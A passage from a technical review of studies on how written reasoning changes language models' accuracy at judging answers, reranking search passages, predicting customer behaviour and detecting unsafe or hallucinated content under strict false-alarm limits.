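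Some of the drop in accuracy with the step-by-step instruction may also come from formatting, because a scoring script can't credit a correct answer it can't find. For one analysis, Wu and colleagues kept only models that gave valid responses more than 90% of the time with the step-by-step prompt, so some models evidently didn't meet that threshold.

Reasoning lowered scores more on items with longer rationales. For four models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, the researchers sorted the items in each task into ten groups by rationale length, then compared scores with and without reasoning on the same items. Scores without reasoning also fell as rationales grew longer, which suggests that items with longer rationales were harder, but scores with reasoning fell faster. GPT-4o's relative loss from reasoning grew from roughly 5% for the shortest rationales to 15% for the longest, and the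 loss for a medical version of Llama grew from about 5% to 22%.

Comparing the same items removes some of the effect of difficulty, but the length of the rationales was left to the models. They may have written most on items they were already likely to get wrong, in which case shortening the rationales wouldn't necessarily help. Accuracy losses were also smaller when a rationale covered more of the medical concepts in the patient's notes. Wrong answers more often followed rationales full of numbers and abbreviations, and a clinician found cases where a model had treated a past condition as a current one.

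### Judging answers

Reasoning has a much better record when a model judges which of two answers is better. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, tested three small Qwen3 models on RewardBench, a set of prompts that each have a better and a worse response. They showed each pair in both orders so that a model couldn't benefit from favouring one position. The table shows accuracy with thinking off and on.

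| Category | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 64.0 → 83.0 | 86.5 → 93.0 | 95.1 → 96.1 |
| Chat Hard | 44.5 → 46.6 | 46.6 → 60.1 | 60.1 → 78.8 |
| Safety | 47.8 → 48.1 | 71.6 → 71.7 | 84.2 → 87.7 |
| Reasoning | 51.5 → 70.3 | 65.8 → 86.9 | 77.1 → 96.1 |

All three models gained about 10 points on average. This fits poorly with the prediction by Nadgir and colleagues that reasoning hurts when there are few options. A judge has only two options, but it may have to check a dozen lines to choose between two solutions to a mathematics problem.

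Thinking also made the 4B judge more consistent. When Jayarao and colleagues swapped the order of the answers, its verdict stayed the same 91.3% of the time with thinking and 83.4% without. When they padded the worse answer with extra words, consistency was 83.5% with thinking and 73.9% without.

Reasoning helped least on safety, where the two smaller models barely improved. A rubric that spelled out what a good refusal looks like raised the 4B model's accuracy to 95.3% without reasoning, compared with 87.7% with reasoning and no rubric. The rubric raised the 1.7B model to 84.5% but lowered the 0.6B model to 44.0%. The larger two models seem to have needed the policy itself, which a model can't work out just by reasoning longer. *Reasoning's Razor* found that reasoning raised overall accuracy in safety detection, so the weak results for safety judges may not apply to detectors.

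Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, found a similar division on RewardBench and two other benchmarks, using Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Reasoning raised accuracy most in mathematics and coding, while accuracy on safety and knowledge questions improved little and sometimes fell. In the individual cases they examined, reasoning helped when the judge had to verify something, made no difference when the better answer was obvious, and did harm when the judge widened the question and brought in irrelevant considerations.

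They also found that, with the 4B model, reasoned verdicts used 3.4 times as many tokens as direct ones on one dataset and 11.2 times as many on another. Jayarao and colleagues had reported an overhead of less than 2x for their 4B judge, but they counted arithmetic operations instead of tokens, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

Zhang and colleagues trained a router, a small network that decides from a question and its two answers whether the judge should reason. On data like its training data, the router matched and often exceeded the accuracy of constant reasoning at about half the computing cost. Because it often did better than constant reasoning, reasoning must have made some verdicts worse. On the three benchmarks, which it had not seen in training, the router still did better than switching reasoning on at random equally often.

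### What predicts a gain

Reasoning is most likely to help when the answer depends on steps that a model can carry out and check in writing. This explains the gains in arithmetic and in judging mathematics and code, and may also apply to images. *Do vision-language models search like humans?* (2026) tested visual search, and one mid-tier model's accuracy on 32-item displays rose from 90% to 98% when thinking was switched on.

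Reasoning can still lower accuracy on a task whose answer the model can check. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether Qwen3.6-27B could identify palindromes, which a model can do by comparing letters. Thinking raised accuracy from 91.9% to 95.5% when the prompt contained no examples, but lowered it from 95.2% to 88.6% when the prompt contained four. Almost all of the loss came from missed palindromes, as the share the model recognised fell from 90.8% to 77.3%. In Guo and colleagues' question-type test, the effect of reasoning was more favourable with four examples, so adding examples doesn't change the effect in a consistent direction.

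Whether a task depends on implicit meaning predicts the benefit of reasoning less well than whether it has checkable steps. In *BrainBench* (2026), extended thinking helped with questions about social intent, which require looking past the literal wording, but hurt on some trick questions where the first answer was right. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested reasoning about other people's beliefs and found that moderate reasoning worked best, while long deliberation was associated with failure. Models often worked backwards from the listed options to justify one of them. Making them reach an answer before matching it to an option made this less common.

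There is also direct evidence that thinking can make models miss implied meaning. The sentence "some of the students passed" usually implies that not all did. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) reports that thinking makes models read "some" and "or" more literally, and that the same happens in German and Chinese translations. For Claude models, though, the effect reversed when the question format changed. Whether a more literal reading raises or lowers accuracy depends on which reading is scored as correct.

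High accuracy without reasoning is a simpler sign that reasoning will help little, because there is little left to gain. GPT-5.2 already scored 95.3 on sentiment, and none of the reasoning strategies changed that by more than 0.7 points. In SyntaxBench, thinking made almost no difference to Gemma4-31B on four tasks where it already made few errors. *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found that thinking raised Qwen3-32B's exact matches on another nearly solved task from 96.1% to 97.6%, and kept thinking off for its main experiments because the gain was too small to justify it.

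Model size affects the benefit of reasoning in two opposing ways. Larger models make fewer mistakes in their reasoning, which fits the smaller losses among strong models in the clinical study and the good results of long reasoning chains in DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2. But they also answer more questions correctly without reasoning. Zhang and colleagues found that larger judge models had less to gain from choosing between the two modes. Model size alone is therefore a poor predictor of whether reasoning will help on a given task.

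Low accuracy doesn't guarantee that thinking will help either, because the input may not contain the answer. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) used three models to predict how individual people had answered survey questions. Thinking changed accuracy by no more than 2 points and made predictions 3 to 21 times slower. One would expect this from the data processing inequality if the survey records leave much of a person's opinion undetermined. But thinking improved the correlation between predicted and actual answers in some settings, in one case from 0.504 to 0.590, so accuracy may not reflect all of the benefit.

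Evidence from the strongest models is more limited. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested how Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-32B judged the credibility of sources with thinking on and off. Specious numbers swayed the models about as much as a plausible description of methods did, and thinking didn't correct this in any of them.

*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) tested a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 285 forced choices at several levels of thinking effort. One measure of how often the model prioritized protecting a particular subject was 27 points lower at maximum effort than with no thinking, although it rose between two of the higher settings. A Claude Sonnet model changed little. The test measures priorities rather than label accuracy, so it shows that thinking still changes some frontier models' choices, but not whether those choices become more accurate.

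## Ranking with and without written reasoning

A ranking depends on small score differences that labels don't capture. When a model scores one item at a time, written reasoning has usually made its rankings worse, sometimes even while improving its labels. Results are more mixed when a model compares a whole list.

Most of the evidence comes from search. A fast first stage, such as the keyword-matching method BM25, finds perhaps 100 candidate passages, and a language model then reranks them. A **pointwise** reranker scores each passage separately and sorts by score. It can process all the passages in parallel, but it never compares them. A **listwise** reranker reads several passages together and writes out an order, such as "[3] > [1] > [2]". Since 100 passages may not fit in one prompt, it often sorts them in windows of 20, starting at the bottom of the list and moving up ten places after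 each sort. A good passage near the bottom has to finish in the top half of every window to keep rising. When reasoning is enabled, a pointwise reranker writes a rationale for every passage, while a listwise reranker writes one for every window.

### Scoring passages one at a time

*Rank1* (2025) introduced a pointwise reranker that reasons before each judgment, and reported large gains on BRIGHT, a benchmark of search queries that require reasoning to match with a useful passage. On BRIGHT's Stack Overflow programming questions, the 7-billion-parameter Rank1 model scored 18.7 on NDCG@10, compared with 7.7 for RankLLaMA-13B, an older reranker that doesn't reason. The two models also differed in size and training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

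Jedidi and colleagues removed those differences. They trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on Rank1's training set, which has about 386,000 examples, each with a query, a passage, a relevance label and a rationale from DeepSeek-R1. They then trained the same models again with the rationales deleted. In a third condition, they forced the models trained to reason to answer immediately by filling the thinking section with a stock statement that the thinking was finished.

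The table shows average NDCG@10 on five test sets from MS MARCO and on the 12 datasets in BRIGHT. MS MARCO is a collection of web searches that also supplied the training data.

| Test and model size | Trained to answer directly | Trained to reason | Trained to reason, reasoning disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO, 1.5B | 61.3 | 55.9 | 56.7 |
| MS MARCO, 3B | 61.5 | 57.8 | 58.3 |
| MS MARCO, 7B | 62.4 | 57.4 | 58.8 |
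| BRIGHT, 1.5B | 19.0 | 15.6 | 11.6 |
| BRIGHT, 3B | 24.6 | 23.6 | 23.4 |
| BRIGHT, 7B | 31.0 | 27.8 | 30.8 |

Direct answers scored higher than reasoning by 5.3, 3.7 and 5.0 points on MS MARCO with the 1.5B, 3B and 7B models respectively, and by 3.4, 1.0 and 3.2 points on BRIGHT. On MS MARCO, they scored higher on every test set at every size. On BRIGHT, reasoning scored higher on four of the 12 datasets with the 1.5B model, six with the 3B model and one, a set of competition mathematics problems, with the 7B model. The first-stage order scored 27.0 on BRIGHT, and the two smaller models made it worse with or without reasoning, so the 7B results are the most informative.

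Disabling the 7B model's reasoning raised its score by 1.4 points on MS MARCO and 3.0 points on BRIGHT. This is stronger evidence against the rationales than the comparison between separately trained models, because it removed only the written reasoning and left the weights the same. The effect depended on model size, as disabling reasoning lowered the 1.5B model's score on BRIGHT by 4.0 points.

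### Better labels and worse rankings

On five MS MARCO test sets, the same 7B model was usually a better classifier with its reasoning on, but its average ranking was worse. To measure classification, Jedidi and colleagues counted a passage as positive if human assessors had rated it highly or perfectly relevant, and applied a cutoff of 0.5 to the model's scores. With reasoning, precision was higher on all five sets, and F1 was 0.7 to 3.0 points higher on four of them.

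The score distributions explain how this can happen. On the 2019 test set, the model that answered directly put 11.4% of its scores between 0.1 and 0.9, and 19.7% above 0.9. The reasoning model put almost none in the middle range and 29.0% above 0.9. With 100 candidates per query, about 29 passages have nearly the same score, but only ten can be in the top ten. This doesn't affect F1, because scores of 0.999 and 0.6 both count as "relevant". It can lower NDCG@10, which is higher when a perfect answer is ranked above a partial one. Disabling the reasoning moved 21.4% of the scores back into the middle range.

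In one example, the query was about how to help a jammed finger, and the passage mainly compared jammed fingers with broken ones, mentioning in passing that a splint can treat both. The reasoning model described the passage as "somewhat relevant" and noted that it left out icing and elevation. It then had to output true or false, and it output true, giving the passage a score of 0.999. The directly trained model gave it 0.374. The rationale's judgment of partial relevance was sensible, but the reasoning model's score didn't reflect it.

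If saturation is the problem, averaging scores across several rationales should help, as the earlier calculation with items A and B suggested. Jedidi and colleagues averaged the scores from eight rationales per passage, which takes more computation than using one. About 20% of scores moved into the middle range, and NDCG@10 rose from 57.4 to 59.2 on MS MARCO and from 27.8 to 30.7 on BRIGHT. This closed about a third of the gap to the directly trained model on MS MARCO and nine-tenths of it on BRIGHT. Saturation is unlikely to explain the whole gap on MS MARCO, because the directly trained model was also the better classifier on all five MS MARCO test sets.

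### Larger models and attempted repairs

Jedidi and colleagues tested only one model family, with models of up to 7 billion parameters. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reasoning in Document Ranking*, repeated the pointwise comparison with Qwen3 models. On BRIGHT, direct answers scored higher than answers that followed written reasoning, by 9.0 points with the 4B model and 6.1 with the 8B model. On BEIR, a broader collection of search tasks, the gaps were 5.3 and 4.3 points.

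Lu and colleagues also found that reasoning improved labels but worsened rankings. In test pools with twice as many irrelevant passages as relevant ones, the 8B model's accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 67.5% with reasoning and 62.7% without. They attribute the worse rankings to poorer calibration (an expected calibration error of 0.151 with reasoning and 0.105 without) and to a bias towards answering "true". Neither explanation is sufficient, because adding a constant to every passage's logit gap would produce more false positives and could ruin calibration without changing the order. Reasoning must also have changed how passages scored relative to each other.

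*Beyond Polarization* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to seven Qwen models with up to 32 billion parameters. After training, direct answers beat reasoning learned from DeepSeek-R1 in 20 of 21 combinations of model and benchmark. With the largest Qwen3 model, direct answers scored 73.7 on the 2019 MS MARCO test set and reasoning scored 70.1. Llama-3.1-8B showed a similar gap, so it isn't specific to Qwen.

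They then replaced DeepSeek-R1's rationales with longer, more structured ones from Gemini-3-Pro, which human annotators preferred for 70% of 200 sampled query-passage pairs. Models trained on the Gemini-3-Pro rationales produced worse rankings in 14 of 21 comparisons. The two training sets also differed in size and filtering, so the rationales may not be the only cause, but annotators' preferences were a poor guide to which text would produce better rankings.

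Chen and colleagues also tried to fix the suspected faults, using Qwen3 models of three sizes on three benchmarks. Reinforcement learning raised the reasoning models' label accuracy to at least that of the direct models in eight of nine cases. Their rankings also improved but remained worse than the direct models' in all nine, by 0.3 to 3.7 points. Passing the finished rationale to a separately trained scoring model still left rankings 0.4 to 7.9 points behind those of the direct models.

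In another repair, aimed at saturation, Chen and colleagues trained models to give a relevance grade from 0 to 4 as well as a true-or-false answer, then combined the expected grade with the probability of "true". On the two MS MARCO test sets, the average gap between direct and reasoning models fell from 8.4 to 4.9 points, and it shrank in all six comparisons, although the paper concludes that the method failed to narrow it. These results support saturation as a partial cause of the gap, but a substantial gap remained.

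Finally, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to state its label both before and after the rationale. Ranking by the first label scored 72.7 on the 2019 test set, while ranking by the second scored 68.2. Scores also fell on the other two benchmarks, from 69.2 to 66.0 and from 22.0 to 19.5. They attribute the drop to the rationale. But the two labels always matched, so the model could have learned to copy the first, which would make the second almost certain even if the rationale had no effect.

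Chen and colleagues describe the rationale as a bottleneck because a finite string of words can't carry all the detail in the model's internal state. But the model still has access to the query and passage when it produces the final label. It seems to rely on its written verdict instead, as Yaldiz and colleagues found when they swapped rationales. If so, a different way of training the model or reading its score might recover the loss.

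### Predicting what customers will do

Retailers want to rank customers by how likely they are to use a coupon, and some train language models on purchase histories to predict this. Such a model can also explain its prediction in the customer's voice. *Scored vs. Generated Readouts in Behavioral Language Models* (Kraisingkorn, Pachtrachai and Modecrua, 2026) tested whether asking for the explanation first affects the prediction. All three researchers work for Amity Group and had developed the method used to train the models.

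The researchers gave each model a customer's history and an offer. In the direct condition, they read the probability of "yes" from the first token. In the other condition, the model wrote a rationale of two to four sentences before they read the probability in the same way. The outcomes came from real records of what customers had done. The table gives the AUC for both conditions, direct first, for versions of Qwen3.5-27B with different training.

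| Training | Southeast Asian grocery coupons | Online shopping vouchers | US grocery campaigns |
|---|---|---|---|
| None for this task | 0.591 / 0.613 | 0.637 / 0.612 | 0.786 / 0.747 |
| Mixed customer decisions, answer first | 0.697 / 0.682 | 0.664 / 0.580 | – |
| Answers from synthetic personas | 0.626 / 0.531 | 0.664 / 0.519 | – |
| Mixed decisions plus examples with rationales | 0.721 / 0.584 | 0.683 / 0.558 | 0.790 / 0.698 |
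| US campaign decisions, answer first | – | – | 0.808 / 0.778 |

Direct reading ranked customers better in 10 of these 11 cases, by up to 14.5 points on a 100-point scale. It also did better in a slightly different test of GPT-5.5 and in a task about products that a shop had stopped selling. In that task, a model that reasoned first put all 380 customers in the same category, while reading the probability directly from the same weights gave an AUC of 0.766.

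Kraisingkorn and colleagues calculate that a result as lopsided as 12 out of 13 would arise by chance about 0.3% of the time. This figure overstates the certainty because it assumes the 13 cases are independent, when they involve the same customers and related models. The confidence intervals for the US campaigns are more convincing, and they exclude zero for every model.

The evidence that rationales worsened the rankings is stronger than the evidence about why. The main comparison kept the weights and the facts in the prompt the same, so the different instructions and the text they produced must have caused the change. On the voucher task, the researchers also changed only the order of the answer and the rationale. AUC was 0.736 with the answer first and 0.649 with the rationale first. Inserting an empty or neutral thinking section barely changed the results (0.745 and 0.744, compared with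 0.748 without one), which suggests that the content of the rationales worsened the rankings.

To find out what was wrong with that content, the researchers looked for patterns in about 9,000 rationales. The strongest predictor of whether a customer would use a grocery coupon was how often they had used coupons before. For the model trained on rationales, the rank correlation between this history and its direct predictions was 0.72. When the model wrote a rationale first, the correlation fell to 0.31, so it relied on the history less even though the number was still in the prompt. Only 17% of the rationales mentioned the history. They tended to give a socially plausible reason instead.

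Many of those reasons were also the same. The three most common openings accounted for 19% of the rationales on grocery coupons and 33% on US campaigns, and most of them were about price, regardless of the customer. Customers with near-identical rationales get near-identical scores, which makes them hard to rank. By contrast, the model trained on US campaign decisions often opened by citing the campaign's track record, the strongest predictor in that task. Its correlation with the track record fell only from 0.74 to 0.72, its three most common openings covered only 10% of rationales, and it lost just 3.0 points of AUC.

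The two patterns are plausible explanations for the gap, but the evidence for them is only correlational. The researchers had detailed records for just four cases, and an unrelated measure would put four cases in the right order by chance one time in 24. They also didn't test whether editing the rationales to mention the strongest predictor would make the rankings recover.

Saturation did not predict the size of the gap. On grocery coupons, the rationale-trained model lost 13.7 points, and 87% of its scores after a rationale were below 0.02 or above 0.98. But on US campaigns, the untrained model had the most saturated scores and lost only 3.9 points. Scores can crowd near zero and still be in the right order, which is all that AUC measures, so this does not necessarily conflict with the passage-reranking results. Averaging three rationales per customer recovered 28% of the gap, so chance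 variation between rationales explains only part of the loss.

Rationales sometimes improved calibration while worsening the ranking. On the grocery coupons, the model trained on mixed decisions gave an average direct probability of 0.76, though only 20% of customers used the coupon. Writing a rationale first improved its Brier score from 0.469 to 0.219 but lowered AUC slightly, from 0.697 to 0.682. Giving every customer the base rate would still have produced a better Brier score, 0.159. Asking for a numerical probability before any verdict produced the best Brier score, 0.149, with an AUC of 0.689. But for the model trained on US campaign decisions, whose direct probabilities were already well calibrated, asking for a number lowered AUC by 4.6 points and improved nothing. Where past outcomes are available, rescaling the direct probabilities could also correct the bias without changing the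 ranking.

The gap was much smaller for GPT-5.5, OpenAI's reasoning model. Its AUC on US campaigns was 0.824 when it gave a number first and 0.810 when it wrote an explanation first, a difference of 1.4 points with a confidence interval of 0.6 to 2.2. OpenAI doesn't expose this model's token probabilities, so the researchers used stated numbers in both conditions. The model also reasons privately before it writes anything, so the result measures the effect of adding a visible explanation to hidden reasoning. It can't show how well GPT-5.5 would rank without any reasoning.

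Gradient-boosted trees, a standard method for tabular data, outperformed the language models wherever the researchers could fit the trees, with an AUC of 0.838 compared with 0.766 on the discontinued products. Much of the useful information was evidently in a few numbers, and a short explanation in a customer's voice is a poor way to weigh them. Reasoning may harm rankings less where the evidence is itself text. Kraisingkorn and colleagues recommend ranking by the direct score and generating the explanation afterwards, so that it can't affect the ranking.

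### Ranking whole lists

The best evidence in favour of reasoning comes from listwise rerankers trained with reinforcement learning. For *ReasonRank*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2025) built a training set of about 13,000 queries covering science, coding, mathematics and web search, with rationales and rankings from DeepSeek-R1. They first trained Qwen2.5 models to imitate these, then rewarded them for good rankings. Besides NDCG@10, the reward counted how many relevant passages reached the top ten, because a ranking can score well within one window and still lose good passages. If a window of 20 has two relevant passages, placing them first and eleventh gives an NDCG@10 of 0.61, but the second falls outside the top half and is not carried into the next window. Placing them ninth and tenth carries both forward, although it gives an NDCG@10 of only 0.36.

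Reasoning appears to have added 2.1 points to the 7B version of ReasonRank's score on BRIGHT. The model scored 35.7, compared with 33.6 when Liu and colleagues trained it on the same rankings without the rationales. RankZephyr, a listwise reranker of the same size that doesn't reason, scored 22.6, but this larger gap can't be attributed to reasoning alone because the two models had very different training data. When ReasonRank was trained on web searches alone, its score fell by 5.7 points.

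Lu and colleagues repeated this control in 2026 with Qwen3 models, using ReasonRank's training data and reward design, and got the opposite result. The table shows both sets of scores on BRIGHT. Scores are comparable only within each study, because the two groups started from different candidate passages.

| Study and model | Training | Direct | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | Imitation only | 33.0 | 33.2 |
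| Liu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | Imitation, then reinforcement | 33.6 | 35.7 |
| Lu and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | Imitation only | 24.1 | 22.4 |
| Lu and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | Imitation, then reinforcement | 25.9 | 25.0 |
| Lu and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | Imitation only | 24.9 | 24.5 |
| Lu and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | Imitation, then reinforcement | 27.1 | 25.9 |

In the original study, nearly all of the benefit of reasoning appeared during reinforcement learning, which added 2.6 points with reasoning and 0.6 without. In the replication, reinforcement learning improved models with and without reasoning by similar amounts. On BEIR, direct ranking also scored higher in all four comparisons, by 0.3 to 1.9 points.

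Lu and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps a model fit its training data without helping it generalise. On 100 training examples, the 8B model scored higher with reasoning than without (87.6 versus 86.9 after reinforcement learning), but on new queries it scored lower with reasoning. The reversal could also come from the different base models or candidate passages. Some of these gaps may be due to chance. When Chen and colleagues retrained a direct pointwise reranker with three random seeds, its scores had a standard deviation of 0.7 points on BRIGHT and 1.7 on the 2019 MS MARCO test set.

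Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *REARANK*, used reinforcement learning alone, starting from just 179 queries with human relevance ratings. They drew many different sets of 20 candidates for each query, which gave about 12,000 training examples. On BRIGHT the trained model scored 17.7, compared with 15.0 for the same Qwen2.5-7B model before training. That gain combines the effects of training and reasoning, so Zhang and colleagues also tested the trained model with its reasoning switched off:

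| | MS MARCO | BEIR | BRIGHT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 65.5 | 50.1 | 15.0 |
| Trained, reasoning off | 68.2 | 52.9 | 16.4 |
| Trained, reasoning on | 72.0 | 54.6 | 17.7 |

About half of the improvement on BRIGHT remained without reasoning. Switching reasoning off made this model worse on all three benchmarks but improved the 7B pointwise reranker. One likely reason is that a listwise model writes out an order, so it can place one passage above another even when it would classify both as relevant. A pointwise model can show that difference only through the probability of a single word.

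The test still doesn't show that reasoning was necessary. REARANK had been trained to rank only with reasoning, so turning reasoning off tested the model on something it hadn't been trained to do. The study lacks a control model trained to rank directly through the same reinforcement learning. The researchers did train a direct model by imitation, which scored 14.7 on BRIGHT, but it differs from REARANK in training method as well as in reasoning. *Rank-R1* (2025), which trained a model to pick the best passage from a small set, has the same problem, because its reasoning models learned by reinforcement while the models they beat learned by imitation.

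In a general-purpose model, reasoning made little difference to list rankings. Zhang and colleagues switched thinking on and off in Qwen3-32B without further training, and its scores changed by 0.6 points on MS MARCO, −0.2 on BEIR and 0.4 on BRIGHT. Longer reasoning doesn't seem to help much either. *Stop Overthinking* (2026) reports diminishing returns from longer rationales in listwise rerankers, and Zhang and colleagues found no clear relationship between REARANK's rationale length and its ranking quality.

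A newer method, *Re3Rank* (Yan, Murawaki and colleagues, 2026), uses a written rationale but takes the scores from a model's attention, the numerical weights that control how much each token draws on earlier ones. One model writes a rationale about the query and all the candidate passages. A second model reads the query, passages and rationale, and the system measures the attention from the rationale's tokens to each passage. It averages these weights over two of the second model's many attention components, chosen because they focus on relevant passages. This gives every passage a continuous score without relying on a one-word verdict or a written order.

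Across nine benchmarks, mostly of question answering, the 4B version averaged 82.2 on NDCG@10, 3.1 points higher than the best of 11 other rerankers, a system that reads attention from the question alone. Even the 0.6B version beat the 32B version of ReasonRank by 1.3 points. The lead over the question-only system may partly reflect different training and the use of two models in sequence, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the rationale. Still, the results show that a system can use written reasoning and rank well, which suggests that some of the losses in pointwise reranking come from how those systems turn reasoning into a score.

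## Detection under strict limits on false alarms

A safety filter screens every message a system receives, and nearly all of them are harmless, so even a small false-positive rate can produce far more false alarms than correct ones. If 1,000 of a million messages are harmful, a filter that flags 76.9% of the harmful messages and 15.3% of the harmless ones catches 769 harmful messages but raises about 153,000 false alarms. These rates come from a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B classifier that reasons before it answers. Its average accuracy is 80.6%, which is a poor guide to how many false alarms it would raise.

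In *Reasoning's Razor* (2025), researchers at Apple argue that deployed detectors often need false-positive rates below 1%. Blocking a harmless request drives users away, and a false alarm from a hallucination detector makes the system rewrite a correct answer. With a 1% limit, the filter in this example would raise about 10,000 false alarms. It would catch 400 of the 1,000 harmful messages with reasoning switched off, but only 138 with it on.

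### Reasoning on and off at a 1% limit

The Apple researchers tested two tasks. In safety detection, the model decides whether a user's prompt or an AI's response is safe. In hallucination detection, it decides whether a supplied text supports an answer. They used three classes of model:

- **Standard models without task-specific training:** two Llama-3 models and three Qwen2.5 models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters.
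- **Reasoning models without task-specific training:** QwQ-32B, K2-Think and a 32B version of DeepSeek-R1.
- **Fine-tuned detectors:** Llama-3-8B for safety, and Lynx-8B and Lynx-70B for hallucinations.

With reasoning off, the researchers added the opening of a label field to the prompt and compared the probabilities of the two allowed labels, such as "Safe" and "Unsafe". With reasoning on, they did the same after the model had written its rationale. They switched off the reasoning models' usual thinking by inserting an empty thinking section.

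The table shows averages over nine safety test sets or six hallucination test sets, weighted by size, with reasoning off and then on.

| Model and task | Accuracy | Recall at 1% false positives | Recall at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, safety | 76.9 → 80.6 | 40.0 → 13.8 | 62.6 → 46.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, safety | 80.5 → 81.8 | 36.1 → 24.1 | 62.5 → 57.8 |
| QwQ-32B, safety | 80.4 → 80.6 | 31.7 → 8.1 | 59.1 → 40.2 |
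| Lynx-8B, hallucinations | 71.9 → 83.0 | 46.5 → 35.4 | 59.0 → 60.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, hallucinations | 81.7 → 83.8 | 51.0 → 32.6 | 64.1 → 65.4 |
| QwQ-32B, hallucinations | 81.4 → 85.8 | 51.8 → 39.2 | 65.6 → 69.1 |

Reasoning raised average accuracy in 16 of the 19 combinations of model and task, but lowered average recall at the 1% false-alarm limit in all 19. AUC can also fail to show this drop. Lynx-8B's AUC rose from 0.843 to 0.876 with reasoning.

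The paper's tables contain exceptions to this pattern, although its text says the pattern holds on every dataset. On CovidQA, a set of questions about COVID-19 research, reasoning raised QwQ-32B's recall at the 1% limit from 26.6% to 70.6%. With reasoning and the ordinary cutoff of 0.5, the model wrongly flagged only 2.4% of the faithful answers, so the threshold for the 1% limit had few false alarms left to exclude.

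### How a few confident errors raise the threshold

Suppose two detectors screen 1,000 safe messages and 100 unsafe ones, and a 1% limit allows ten false alarms. One detector writes out its reasoning before scoring each message, and the other scores it directly. The reasoning detector gives almost every message a score near 0 or 1. With a cutoff of 0.99, it catches 85 unsafe messages but raises 30 false alarms, which exceeds the limit. The direct detector makes more mistakes at a cutoff of 0.5, including 60 false alarms, but raising the cutoff to 0.8 reduces the false alarms to 10 and still catches 60 unsafe messages.

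| | Reasoning detector | Direct detector |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe messages flagged at 0.5 | 85 | 80 |
| Safe messages flagged at 0.5 | 30 | 60 |
| Accuracy at 0.5 | 95.9% | 92.7% |
| Recall with ten false alarms allowed | about 28% | 60% |

The direct detector can meet the limit with a threshold of 0.8. The reasoning detector needs a threshold inside its top cluster, high enough to exclude 20 of the 30 confident errors. If the order within that cluster is random, the threshold also excludes two-thirds of the 85 correct flags, which leaves about 28. If all 115 scores are identical, any threshold that meets the limit excludes all of them, and recall falls to zero.

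The damage therefore depends on the number of confident errors as well as on score saturation. If the reasoning detector had made eight confident errors instead of 30, it would have met the false-alarm limit and kept all 85 correct flags.

One example in the Apple study shows how such an error can develop. The researchers gave Llama-3-8B, without fine-tuning, a safe message from the ToxicChat test set. They cut off the model's rationale after each token, added the label field and read the probability of "unsafe". It rose from 9% at the start of the rationale to 99% by the end. The message hadn't changed, so the increase came from the model conditioning on its own text.

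On average, the probability also rose during the rationales that led to false alarms. This average overstates the case against reasoning, because it covers only rationales that ended in the wrong label, and these are likely to drift towards it. A separate count for Llama-3-8B also includes the cases that reasoning corrected. Without reasoning, the model flagged 1,095 safe examples. Reasoning cleared 705 of them and added 63 new false alarms, leaving 453. Recall at the 1% limit still fell slightly, from 31.8% to 29.5%, so the remaining false alarms were evidently hard to separate from correct flags.

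### Stated confidence and combined scores

The effect of reasoning reversed when the Apple researchers asked QwQ-32B to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100. The table shows the model's average recall on the safety test sets at the 1% limit.

| Score | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| Stated confidence | 10.0% | 15.5% |

Stated confidence still performed worse than token probabilities, with or without reasoning. Its recall was zero on five of the nine test sets without reasoning and on four with reasoning. The two kinds of score ranked examples similarly overall, with average rank correlations above 0.8, but stated confidence produces many ties. If 3% of safe messages share the highest stated confidence, no threshold can flag anything without exceeding a 1% false-alarm limit. This is a problem for users of closed models, which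 often don't expose token probabilities.

Averaging the token scores from the two modes recovered much of the lost recall. For QwQ-32B on CovidQA, recall was 79.2% with the combined score, 70.6% with reasoning and 26.6% without. The paper reports that combining consistently matched or beat the better mode, but on safety the combined score had the highest average recall for only three of the five standard models. For Qwen2.5-32B, it reached 33.0%, better than reasoning alone (24.1%) but worse than answering directly (36.1%). Combining also requires running the detector twice.

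Telling the model to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain also partly fixed the problem. On ToxicChat, this raised QwQ-32B's recall with reasoning from 21.5% to 40.1%, but direct answers remained better overall.

Developers at Meta had the same problem with content moderation models trained by reinforcement learning. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, attribute the clustered scores to rationales that already state the verdict. They propose averaging over several sampled rationales or prompting the model to reconsider its first decision.

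### Safety classifiers in 2026

Later tests found similar losses in classifiers built to reason, but they don't isolate the cause as well. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) trained Llama-3.2-1B on the same safety data with and without rationales, and both versions had F1 scores of about 81.4. But for the test at a 1% false-positive rate, Na compared different architectures. A 395-million-parameter encoder, which reads the whole text and outputs only a label, caught 44.8% of harmful cases, while a reasoning classifier caught 10.1%. The encoder's newer pretraining or different design could explain part of that gap.

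A follow-up, *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026), covered classifiers that read images as well as text. Na found that 99.8% of a 3B reasoning classifier's scores were at 0 or 1, and that the classifier kept only about a tenth of its recall at the 1% limit. Some of those ties could come from rounding. Na ran the models in a 16-bit format that rounds 0.999 to 1, so computing the probabilities in that format would erase small differences between high scores.

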